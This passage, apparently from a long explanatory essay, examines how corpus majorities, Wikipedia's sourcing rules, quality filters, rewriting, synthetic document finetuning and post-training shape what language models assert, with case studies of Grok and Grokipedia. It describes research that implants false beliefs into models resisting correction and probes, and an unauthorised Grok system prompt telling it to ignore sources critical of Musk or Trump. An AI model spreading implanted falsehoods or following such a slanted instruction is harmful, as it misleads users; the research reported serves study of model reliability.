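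A stricter threshold also prevents contradictions. With k propositions, counting each one and its denial as a single proposition, the group accepts an answer only if more than (k − 1)/k of the sources support it. For P, Q and "P and Q", this means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the sources then reject each accepted answer, so at least one source accepts them all. Since that source is consistent, the accepted answers must be too. But exactly two thirds of the reference works support each majority answer about the drug, so under this rule the group takes no position on any of the three questions. With 100 connected propositions, an answer would need more than 99% support, and a medical corpus contains far more than 100.

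Some disagreements don't cause the problem. Suppose the sources can be put in a single order so that, on every question, all those answering yes come before or after all those answering no. The majority answer will then always match the middle source's answer. Because that source's answers are consistent, the majority's are too. But a developer can't assume the sources can be ordered this way.

Language models learn which claims occur together, not just how often each claim is made. An ideal model that samples an answer covering all three points, and matches the frequencies of whole documents, will give the position of Reference A, B or C, each a third of the time, and won't contradict itself within an answer. But different users will get different positions, and if the model uses greedy decoding for three separate questions, its answers will again contradict each other.

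### When the consensus was wrong

Expert agreement has sometimes lasted for decades and then reversed. In 1912, the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, partly because nobody could convincingly explain what would move a continent. Evidence from the ocean floor persuaded most of them during the 1960s.

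Stomach ulcers are a more recent case. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed them on excess acid, often together with stress. The Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in patients' stomachs and argued that it caused many ulcers. Many specialists doubted this because they believed bacteria couldn't live in stomach acid. By the mid-1990s, antibiotics had become a standard treatment for ulcers caused by the bacterium, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize.

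Polling more gastroenterologists in 1983 wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because they had learned from similar textbooks that the stomach was nearly sterile. They were like the sources in the earlier calculation that share misleading evidence.

Defenders of consensus can fairly reply that people remember Wegener, Marshall and Warren because they turned out to be right, and forget the far more numerous challengers who were wrong. A model that distrusted every consensus would make more mistakes than one that accepted them all. Specialists also gathered the evidence that overturned the old views, which is a reason to trust their methods over time, even if not every conclusion they hold in a given year.

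But this defence supports only treating consensus as evidence, not the original argument's conclusion that the model should learn the majority answer. In 1983, most doctors wrongly believed that acid and stress caused most ulcers. A model that had learned that doctors believed this, along with the evidence for the bacterium, would have been more useful to a doctor than one that had learned only that acid and stress cause most ulcers.

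### Open questions and questions of value

The majority answer on its own also leaves out how large the majority was. In Condorcet's setting, with both answers equally likely at the start, the odds in favour of the majority answer are

(p / (1 − p))ᵐ

where m is the number of votes by which it wins. Suppose p is 55%. If 101 independent sources split 51 to 50, m is 1 and the majority answer has a probability of only 55%. If they split 99 to 2, m is 97 and the odds are more than 100 million to one. A developer who keeps only the winning answer in the corpus trains the model to be equally certain in both cases. Keeping every statement preserves the split, but then copying can distort it.

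On some questions, the evidence can't settle the answer, however many people examine it. Writers have named many different suspects in the Whitechapel murders of 1888, which the press attributed to "Jack the Ripper". One name must appear most often in their books, but the best answer is still that nobody knows who committed the murders. If a developer always trains a model on the majority answer, the model won't learn this unless the developer counts "unknown" as an answer. Even then, books may underrepresent that answer, because authors who think the case is unsolved may have less reason to write one.

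Questions of value raise a different difficulty, because the jury theorem applies only when there is an answer that is correct independently of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parliament deciding whether to spend more on health. The decision depends partly on facts, such as how many lives the money would save, and partly on what matters more, which a count of opinions may not be able to establish.

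Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers. A defender of consensus doesn't have to believe in moral facts independent of people, since a society's earlier agreement on its values could be the standard for later decisions. But the developer would still have to choose which society to use. Some questions are also ambiguous. People who disagree about who should be president may be answering different questions, because some are asking who would best serve the public good and others are asking who would best satisfy voters' preferences.

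A majority opinion about values can still show what people prefer. If 70% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre, a model can report that figure accurately. But the figure isn't evidence that the ban is right in the way that matching readings from 70% of a set of independent thermometers are evidence of the temperature.

### How Wikipedia handles disagreement

Wikipedia's volunteers deal with disputed claims every day and have written rules for handling them. Under the verifiability policy, an editor who is sure that something is true still can't add it unless a reliable source has already published it. The policy once described its threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay by contributors rather than a rule, explains this wording and argues that material should also conform to known facts.

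An older copy of Wikipedia's verifiability policy tells editors to present each side and give it due weight when reliable sources disagree. Editors aim to represent significant views in proportion to their place in the reliable literature. In an article on the drug from the earlier example, they might describe the view of most clinical reviews at length, attribute a dissenting view to the specialists who hold it, and omit a theory that appears only on a blog. The reader learns who disagrees and roughly how widely, and the editors don't have to decide who is right.

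Wikipedia's approach avoids some of the problems with a simple majority, because it doesn't force one answer onto an open question and can describe a dispute about values without settling it. Anyone can read the rules and challenge an edit in public. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta argues that this open process makes Wikipedia more accountable than an encyclopaedia written by software and corrected only by a chatbot.

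Wikipedia editors have to decide which sources are reliable, and they don't always agree on what role that decision should play. In September 2022, one editor changed the neutrality policy to make clear that only views in reliable sources carry weight. Another reversed the change, arguing that a view's prominence doesn't depend on whether some editors call its source reliable (Wikipedia talk page, *Neutral point of view/Archive 61*). Their disagreement raises the question of whether consensus means agreement among everyone or only among trusted sources.

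Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, objects to due weight itself. He recalls that his 2002 draft of the neutrality policy told editors to represent all sides fairly and never imply that one was correct. He contrasts this with the current policy, which asks editors to include only views that reliable sources have published and to present them in proportion. DiResta reports that he has also proposed separate articles for opposing viewpoints and an end to what he calls "source blacklists". His approach would protect a minority that happens to be right, such as Marshall and Warren in 1983, but it would give readers little help in distinguishing their work from a theory that every specialist had tested and rejected.

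To show what looser sourcing rules produce, DiResta cites an analysis by Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Grokipedia, Elon Musk's machine-written alternative to Wikipedia. On controversial subjects, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's pages. The comparison relies on Wikipedia's own ratings, so someone who rejects those ratings can't use it to judge which site's sources are more accurate. The 53% figure also shows that Wikipedia's editors often don't follow their own ratings.

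Even when editors follow the rules, articles can leave out true claims and include false ones. Wikipedia treats facts known only from firsthand experience as original research, which articles can't include. The worker who saw three colleagues injured in a chemical spill would have to wait until a reliable outlet published the story, and the agency's denial could stand in the article until then. Articles can't include an expert's unpublished findings either. When a scientific consensus is wrong, Wikipedia will normally reflect it until the published literature changes.

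A developer could train a model on text that attributes disputed claims and describes how much support they have. Wikipedia's editors produce such text by arguing at length over individual sentences, but nobody does that for the billions of web pages in a modern corpus.

### Language models as "consensus machines"

Some writers think models already provide a useful consensus. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather argues in *Consensus machines* (The Climate Brink, 2025) that models usually give mainstream scientific answers about climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified crops, subjects that divide the American public. He finds that even Grok does this, though its developers have tried to make its answers fit their own views.

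Hausfather contrasts this with web search, where people can scroll past NASA's page on climate change until they find a sceptic's blog. A chatbot gives one answer, and users generally have to push it before it casts doubt on well-established science. If many people used chatbots, they might agree on more facts, and findings from scientific journals and government reports might reach people who never read those sources. He also sees a less hopeful possibility, in which companies build models for different political audiences and people choose the one they agree with.

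His argument has practical force even if the majority is sometimes wrong. Most people can't evaluate climate models or vaccine trials for themselves, so a tool that usually gives them the specialists' view would be better than many of their alternatives.

But Hausfather himself describes a model's "consensus" as whatever the training data and later training make most likely for a given prompt, not as a vote of experts. A copied press release can count many times as much in the corpus as a specialist's one careful paper. A mainstream answer about vaccines also doesn't prove that most of the corpus agrees with it, because the answer may come from post-training or retrieval.

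Jim Waldo and Soline Boussard of Harvard compare language models to crowdsourcing, according to The Decoder's *LLMs are 'consensus machines' similar to crowdsourcing, Harvard study finds*. They say a model completes "grass is" with "green" because that word most often follows the phrase, not because grass is green. They argue that models are therefore reliable on general topics but prone to mistakes on specific questions, which fits the finding that models recall rarely mentioned facts poorly.

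In economics, language models can be compared with an actual vote of experts, which is rarely possible. The IGM Economic Experts Panel regularly asks leading economists whether they agree with economic and policy statements. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) tested 15 models against 45,983 individual responses to 885 of these statements. The models mostly leaned the same way as the experts, which supports Hausfather's view. They did worse when the experts were divided, and Gürdal and Torul also found that the models' success depended on how much training text covered a subject.

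Some of that decline is expected, because a narrow majority is harder to predict than an overwhelming one. The result still matters to users, who are more likely to need help with a question that experts dispute than with one they agree on. Agreement with the panel also doesn't show that the models were following experts in particular. On many economic questions, the experts' view may also be the most common one in the corpus, in which case a model that only followed the most common view would get the same score. A better test would use questions on which a survey of specialists and a count of documents give different majority answers.

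The panel also shows how much work it takes to measure expert consensus. The organisers had to choose the economists, write each statement precisely and record who agreed. They received about 52 responses per statement on average, and in about 15 years they covered 885 statements in one field. A chatbot's users ask about every field, so for most of their questions the developer has no such vote to put into the corpus.

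## Filtering, reweighting and rewriting the training data

A developer who can't poll experts on every question can still drop documents from the corpus, give some more weight, rewrite others, or have a model write new ones that assert a chosen claim. All these methods affect the trained model's answers, and several raise its test scores. Their effect on accuracy depends on how the developer picks the text, which seldom involves checking facts.

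### How a quality filter scores pages

Common Crawl is too large for people to read, so developers filter it with software called a quality classifier. They choose a small reference set of text they consider good, such as books or Wikipedia articles, and a random sample of web pages for comparison. The classifier learns to tell the two apart, then scores every page. Developers keep only the highest-scoring pages for the corpus.

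Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show what an ideal classifier of this kind measures:

score = P(page | reference set) / (P(page | reference set) + P(page | ordinary web))

The classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a page whose features are nine times as common in the reference set as on the ordinary web. Suppose one encyclopaedia-style page says antibiotics cure colds and another, in the same style, says they don't. Both will score about 0.9 unless the classifier has learned something about antibiotics from its reference set. Most classifiers are small models that mainly detect vocabulary, topic and style.

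Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested whether such scores track factual reliability. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 from its published description and trained it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random Common Crawl pages, which it did with about 92% accuracy. They then scored 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual reliability and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two sets. The ratings cover whole outlets, so some articles from the unreliable ones were probably accurate, but a filter that tracked truth should still have scored the reliable outlets higher on average.

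Among 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers, the filter tended to give higher scores to those from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more urban and more educated areas. Each effect was modest, with scores about one percentage point higher where home values were twice as high. All the school and neighbourhood features together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Topic mattered far more, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which would put the worker's forum post about the chemical spill at a disadvantage.

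A filter that ignores truth can still change which answer is in the majority. Take the 1,000 invented statements again, with 700 for A and 300 for B. If the filter keeps the same fraction of each, A's corpus share stays at 70%. But if most statements of A are in casual posts, of which the filter keeps 10%, and most statements of B are in polished articles, of which it keeps 50%, A's share becomes

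(700 × 0.1) / (700 × 0.1 + 300 × 0.5) ≈ 32%

Filtering gives each document a weight of one or zero. Developers can also use weights in between, for example by sampling web pages so that the mixture resembles the reference set that defines "quality". Nait Saada and colleagues found that this sampling made models better at predicting the reference set, but lacked whatever makes classifier filtering improve test scores. When they made a classifier filter stricter, their models generally did better on a test of school science but often got worse at predicting the reference set.

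They explain this with the formula above. A page can score well by being unlike the ordinary web without being very typical of the reference set, so the filter works mostly by removing junk. They also tested whether the score measures quality in a deeper sense. If it did, training on high-scoring text should make a model better even at predicting low-scoring text, because clean text is easier to learn from. They saw this pattern with mixtures of clean and dirty documents, but not with classifier-selected text. They conclude that these classifiers measure something close to similarity of style or subject.

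### Educational filters

Many developers now filter for educational value instead. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes the making of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus. Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, with instructions to focus on knowledge at the level of primary and middle school. A much smaller classifier, trained to imitate those scores, then scored all of FineWeb, a web corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Keeping only the pages that scored at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens.

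The team then trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. The educational filter raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, the broad set of exam questions, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

These large gains don't show that the filter removed falsehoods. It increased the share of text about education, history and culture and reduced the share about business, law and entertainment. Models recall facts better when more documents mention them, so a corpus with more text about school subjects should produce better exam results even if the filter discards true and false pages at the same rate.

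Later results also suggest that the benefit depends on the subject and the model. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a web corpus that uses simpler filters. FineWeb-Edu raised science accuracy by 2.1 percentage points in a model with 240 million weights and by 2.5 points in one with a billion. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it raised the smaller model's score by 5.0 points but lowered the larger model's by 4.4. *TBDFiltering* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's scoring prompt in a different filter and found improvements over random selection on eight common tests.

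The same idea of quality has spread to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a classifier for educational quality trained only on English pages could select multilingual training text that gave better results than text chosen without such a filter. This helps with languages that have few labelled examples, but it means one model's ratings of English web pages can influence which Turkish or Vietnamese pages a model is trained on.

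Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how easily style can change a page's FineWeb-Edu score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages (7% according to the abstract) went from rejected to accepted. Scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined.

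Some of that rise may be justified, because a well-organised page can be easier to learn from than a messy one. The rewriting model may also have changed some of the content. But tidy headings can help a page of false medical advice as much as an accurate one, and anyone who wants to get a false claim into a corpus can add them too.

Part of the problem is the scores the classifier learned from. Students who rated 100 of the documents by the same rules scored them 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did. The researchers picked documents whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages.

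### Training without a filter

Filtering may become less useful as models grow. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For small models, some filtered versions were always better. But for models with at least 330 million weights, the unfiltered sample gave the best results if training went on long enough, with many passes over the same text. Adding documents with their words in random order even helped the larger models, perhaps because a shuffled sentence about France and Paris still shows that the two words occur together.

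This work measured how well a model predicted three other collections of text, so the results are weak evidence about whether the model's answers are true. Mohri and colleagues also estimate that using all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection without a filter would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs.

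They offer a simple mathematical model of why junk does so little harm. Imagine a linear network that can store r separate patterns, and let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the strengths of the patterns in the data, from strongest to weakest. The lowest error it can reach is

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

A small network has to leave out some patterns, so junk can displace useful material. Once the network's capacity, r, is as large as the number of patterns, the only remaining error comes from noise, and the network can store the junk without losing anything else.

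The proof assumes that the inputs for different tasks are completely separable, as random letters are easy to separate from a page about France. A false statement about France doesn't meet this condition. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" begins with the same words as the true sentence, so the two train the model to predict different words in the same place. Mohri and colleagues accept that a model trained on enough such sentences would learn the wrong capital, and they identify false content that looks like good text as the harmful kind of data.

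They argue that Common Crawl contains little of it. As a brief check, they searched for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the official answer. The table gives the average number of pages per question.

| Subject | Pages supporting the answer | Pages refuting it |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
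| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages outnumber refuting ones by at least twelve to one. However, these are exam questions with settled answers, and the team deliberately included subjects with rare keywords, which seldom appear in popular misconceptions. The result may be very different for home remedies or recent politics. It also depends on the exam's answers being right, since a mistake shared by the exam and the web would count as support.

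### Removing a subject

Some developers want a model to lack certain knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous uses of biology out of the pretraining data of open-weight models. Anyone can train such a model further, and it is fairly easy to remove refusals learned in post-training but harder to add information the model never learned.

The filtered models lacked knowledge of the subject, but they didn't learn contrary beliefs about it. A model would learn A if only the 300 statements of B were deleted. Deleting all 1,000 statements leaves it with neither answer, so it may guess, as models do when a person's birthday is missing from the training data.

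The models could also still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. Models learn general skills such as reading and reasoning from the rest of the corpus, so a model with web search can recover much of what the filter removed. This makes removing a subject less effective as a safeguard, but it helps a developer who leaves out an unreliable subject and supplies trusted documents through retrieval.

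Removing whole subjects requires less of a developer than the other methods do. The developer has to decide which subjects are dangerous and recognise pages about them, but doesn't need to know which of those pages are right. However, this also removes accurate pages. A developer who removed everything about vaccines and autism would delete both the claim of a link and the studies that refuted it, and the model would be unable to answer a worried parent's questions about it.

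### Rewriting documents

A developer can have a language model rewrite a bad page instead of discarding it. The developer can also have a model write new textbooks and exercises from scratch. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar et al., 2023) popularised this second method. It describes a small programming model trained partly on machine-written textbooks. Synthetic text can state a fact clearly, repeat it in different words and leave out advertisements, which should make the fact easier to learn.

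A rewriting model may change a text's content as well as its wording. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that earlier projects rewrote web pages in Wikipedia's style without explicit rules on how much the model could alter. In its prompts for turning a scientific text into a lecture, *Deep Ignorance* instructs the model to keep every number and technical term, but also to include clear explanations, relevant examples and connections to the real world. If the source lacks these, they come from the rewriting model's own weights.

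Rewriting can replace scattered errors with the same error repeated across many pages. Suppose that 1,000 pages give the length of a river, 700 of them correctly and 300 with various errors. A rewriting model has learned one wrong figure and changes half of all the pages to match it. The new corpus has 350 pages with the right length, 150 with various errors and 500 with the rewriting model's figure. With greedy decoding, a model trained on the original pages would have given the right length. A model trained on the new corpus gives the wrong one, because of 500 pages that all depend on the rewriting model.

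If the rewriting model had learned the right length, the same process would have raised the number of correct pages from 700 to 850. Rewriting therefore spreads whatever the model has learned, right or wrong. Using several models might help, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ, and models trained on similar web text probably share many mistakes. Keeping the original pages alongside the rewritten ones would at least preserve evidence that contradicts the rewriting model.

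### Training a model on a chosen claim

Synthetic document finetuning goes further than rewriting. The developer picks a claim, has a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, and trains an existing model on them. Researchers mostly use false claims, because they couldn't tell whether the training worked if the model already gave the right answer beforehand.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues tested how deep the effect goes, using a method that Wang and colleagues developed earlier in 2025. They started with several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and consequences. A model proposed types of document, such as news articles and academic papers, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the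 combined set.

One of their 24 false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model could learn to repeat this claim without using it anywhere else, so the team also set indirect tasks. They asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model generally answered in line with the false temperature. Training on false laws of gravity also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

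The researchers then told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the mistake in a text that made the claim, and had a second model argue against it for four turns. Most of the implanted claims persisted, and the trained model sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. Longer reasoning didn't correct the claims either. A Qwen model trained in the same way mentioned that 350°F was common advice while working through the cake question, then answered 450°F.

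Two other methods did worse. One put the claim in the prompt, using the best of 20 persuasive versions. The prompted model used the claim in related tasks about as well as the trained one, but often gave it up when challenged. This fits the idea that a prompt leaves the model's stored knowledge unchanged.

The other method, AlphaEdit, changes particular weights directly. It finds the network's internal representation of a subject, such as France, and links it to a new object, such as Rome instead of Paris. That can work for a pair of names, but the team wanted to insert whole stories. A short version of a claim like "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%" loses the context that connects it to related facts. In a long version, the edit attaches to the surrounding words as well as the subject. The edited models rarely applied a claim consistently.

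Variety in the documents mattered more than their apparent authority. A model trained on paraphrases of the original description did well on direct questions, but one trained on more varied documents did much better on indirect ones. Making the people and institutions in the documents look more or less credible had little effect. This is some evidence against a strong role for source cues, but every document supported the same claim, so the experiment didn't test whether credibility matters when sources conflict.

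The claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Five million tokens would be less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus. But these documents came last in training, which probably strengthened their effect, as with the scripted Chinese news articles. Training on so many documents about one claim also led models to sometimes bring it up when answering loosely related questions. The ordinary web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document both reduced this.

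### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

The method worked less well on claims that conflict with much of what a model has already learned. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law) used the false law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the mistake when the team asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law.

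Probes of the model's activations also separated plausible claims from implausible ones. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. In a harder test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and trained new probes specifically to distinguish true claims from implanted falsehoods. They tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data.

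| Kind of false claim | Example | Result of the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Probes detected none |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Probes missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Probes detected these |
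| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Probes detected these |

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and a probe could pick up traces of that. The implanted true claims controlled for such clues, though perhaps not completely.

Before training, the team measured how much probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This was a good predictor of success, explaining roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their tests. A likely reason is that a false claim about gravity conflicts with a great deal of other text, on subjects from planetary orbits to tides, while few documents depend on which golf tour Dustin Johnson joined. The synthetic documents can outweigh direct statements of the true law of gravity, but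 much of what follows from that law remains in the weights, and asking the model for criticism can bring it out.

Training on more documents partly makes up for a claim's implausibility. Training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000 worked just as well for the more plausible claims, but it lowered agreement with one implausible claim from 80% to 50%. A developer trying to correct a widespread misconception may face the same difficulty, because many connected claims can support a misconception too.

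Later work has used the method for other purposes. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model on documents paired with a statement of the relevant fact, so that it would learn to accept new facts given in the same way. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but when users pushed back over several turns, the model gave in more than models trained on a single claim did. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic documents about a model's specification, a text that sets out how it should behave. Two models given the same later training could adopt different values depending on which specification the documents were about.

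The effects of training on opinions seem to spread less evenly. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. It found that the political shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, though it still affected results on a test of gender bias.

### The need for a judge

Synthetic document finetuning doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. The procedure that taught a model that cakes should be baked at 450°F could also teach it the correct limit for lead or the name of a newly elected minister. The developer has to know the right answer beforehand and can't get it from the model afterwards, because ordinary truth probes classified the implanted falsehoods as true.

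Quality filters also rely on an earlier judgement. According to *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on a family of small models, developers mostly choose the good examples for a classifier by hand or with a language model's scores. The MiniCPM4 team instead trained a model on candidate examples and kept those that improved its results. This replaces opinion with measurement, but the measurement depends on tests whose answers somebody had to write. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was likewise trained to reproduce Llama's scores, which served as the ground truth.

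An imperfect judge can still improve the training data, but only if it is right more often than the text it corrects. Suppose that every question has two possible answers, and the developer deletes every statement of the answer the judge rejects. The trained model is then right whenever the judge is. Without the deletions, a model using greedy decoding gives the majority answer in the corpus. If that answer is right on 85% of questions, a judge that is right on 90% raises the model's accuracy by five percentage points, and one that is right on 80% lowers it by five. If the judge is a language model trained on the same web text, it will often be wrong on the same questions as the majority, so it may correct few of the majority's errors.

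There are better ways to check some kinds of claim. Software can verify a calculation, a list of retractions can identify withdrawn papers, and an official register can show who holds a post. A developer could use each of these for the claims it covers and leave other conflicting statements in the corpus unchanged.

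## Standards of truth set by companies and governments

Calculations and official registers can settle only some kinds of claim. For the rest, a person or an institution has to decide what a model should treat as correct. A company can make that decision when it chooses the corpus, or later through post-training, instructions that accompany every question, or the documents it lets the model search. Governments have also begun to set conditions, mostly on a model's answers and less often on its training data.

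### Changing answers after pretraining

Post-training can make an answer more or less probable without changing the corpus. In a common form of reinforcement learning, each answer y earns a reward r(y), and the model pays a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. Write π₀ for the probabilities before this training and π for those after it. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

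where β sets the size of the penalty. The best solution is

π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

The invented model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. If raters give B a reward one point higher than A's and β is 0.5, the odds of B rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 76%. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the model almost always answers B. In both cases, the raters' preferred answer becomes more likely than the majority answer in the corpus, whether or not B is true.

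By the same formula, the right answer remains unlikely if its initial probability is low enough. Suppose the answer is the name of a minister the model has never read about, and the model gives that name a probability of one in a billion. A factor of 22,000 raises this only to about 0.002%. In practice, the model would probably never produce the name during training, so nobody could reward it. Further training on documents that state the name would work better.

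Post-training can still teach a model to decline to answer instead of guessing. In an article accompanying *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI (2025) compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The models differ in more than their post-training, but the results are consistent with this claim, since the newer model guessed far less without getting more answers right.

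A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company puts before every conversation. It takes effect at once and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In February 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok chatbot an instruction to disregard any source that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company acknowledged this, said that nobody had authorised the instruction and withdrew it, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok*.

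In *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025), The New York Times measured the effect of later instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had shifted the answers to more than half of the questions to the right and about a third to the left. A few sentences of instruction could therefore change many answers. Many of the questions concerned opinions, so the test is weaker evidence about plain facts.

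Retrieval can override pretraining when the search finds a good document. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated over 18 years. Each model had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given. Ordinary web search helped only moderately, but summaries of PolitiFact's own articles raised the models' scores on a combined measure of accuracy by an average of 233%. These summaries nearly gave the models the answers, so the result mainly shows that models tend to adopt the verdict of a document selected for them.

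Without such selection, a published correction may have little effect. When Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online, several models repeated misinformation both before and after the charity wrote about it.

### Musk's plan to retrain Grok

In June 2025, Musk said that xAI would use Grok 3.5, which he might call Grok 4, to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain the model on the result. He argued that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage", and he had earlier complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He asked users of his social network, X, to submit "divisive facts", by which he meant statements that were politically incorrect but true.

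Grok had learned from the same kind of text that Musk distrusted, so its rewriting could spread the errors he wanted to delete. Someone would also have to check each "divisive fact" submitted at his request, because a claim's divisiveness is a poor guide to its truth.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. The company's model card, a short document describing the model, lists public internet data, data from third parties, users and contractors, and "internally generated data" as its training sources. Rewritten documents could belong to the last category, but the card doesn't say how much of it there was or what it contained. It therefore remains unknown whether xAI retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus, on a small rewritten part of one, or on none at all.

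Grok rewrote a large part of Wikipedia to produce the website Grokipedia. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) reports that Musk said programmers had told the model to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". An encyclopaedia can have some weight in a training corpus. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that Wikipedia supplied about 3 billion tokens of GPT-3's training data and made up 3% of the weighted mixture. But the existence of Grokipedia doesn't show that xAI trained a model on it.

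### Grokipedia's sources and errors

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles, about 12% as many as the English Wikipedia. The matching Wikipedia articles had received roughly 69% of that site's page views for the month. Triedman and Mantzarlis (*What did Elon change?*, 2025) downloaded 99.8% of the new encyclopaedia within three days and compared it with Wikipedia.

Researchers compared Grokipedia's articles with Wikipedia's. They cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens, used a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the cosine similarity between the lists. About 56% of Grokipedia's articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these had an average similarity of 0.90 to the originals. The others averaged 0.77. Some articles without the notice also copied passages word for word,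 including one about an Indian power station that kept Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

The two sites differed more in their sources. To judge those sources, Triedman and Mantzarlis used ratings by Wikipedia's editors and reliability scores that other researchers had compiled from several expert ratings of news sites.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
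| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source on their blacklist | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with an outside score of at least 0.6 out of 1 | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The outside scores matter because Musk rejects the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, and these scores support the same conclusion. The third row exaggerates the gap somewhat because Grokipedia's articles cite about twice as many sources as Wikipedia's, which gives each article more chances to include a bad one. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, a service connected with Wikipedia, though he did this research independently.

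Poor sources don't prove that an article is wrong. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact, checked Grokipedia's article about himself and counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. He found none in Wikipedia's 700-word version. Only seven of the 32 were details that Grok seemed to have made up. A second Grokipedia article, titled with just his name, merged his life with that of a baseball player also called Bill Adair. Two articles are a small sample, but the subject of a biography can notice mistakes that an outside reader would miss.

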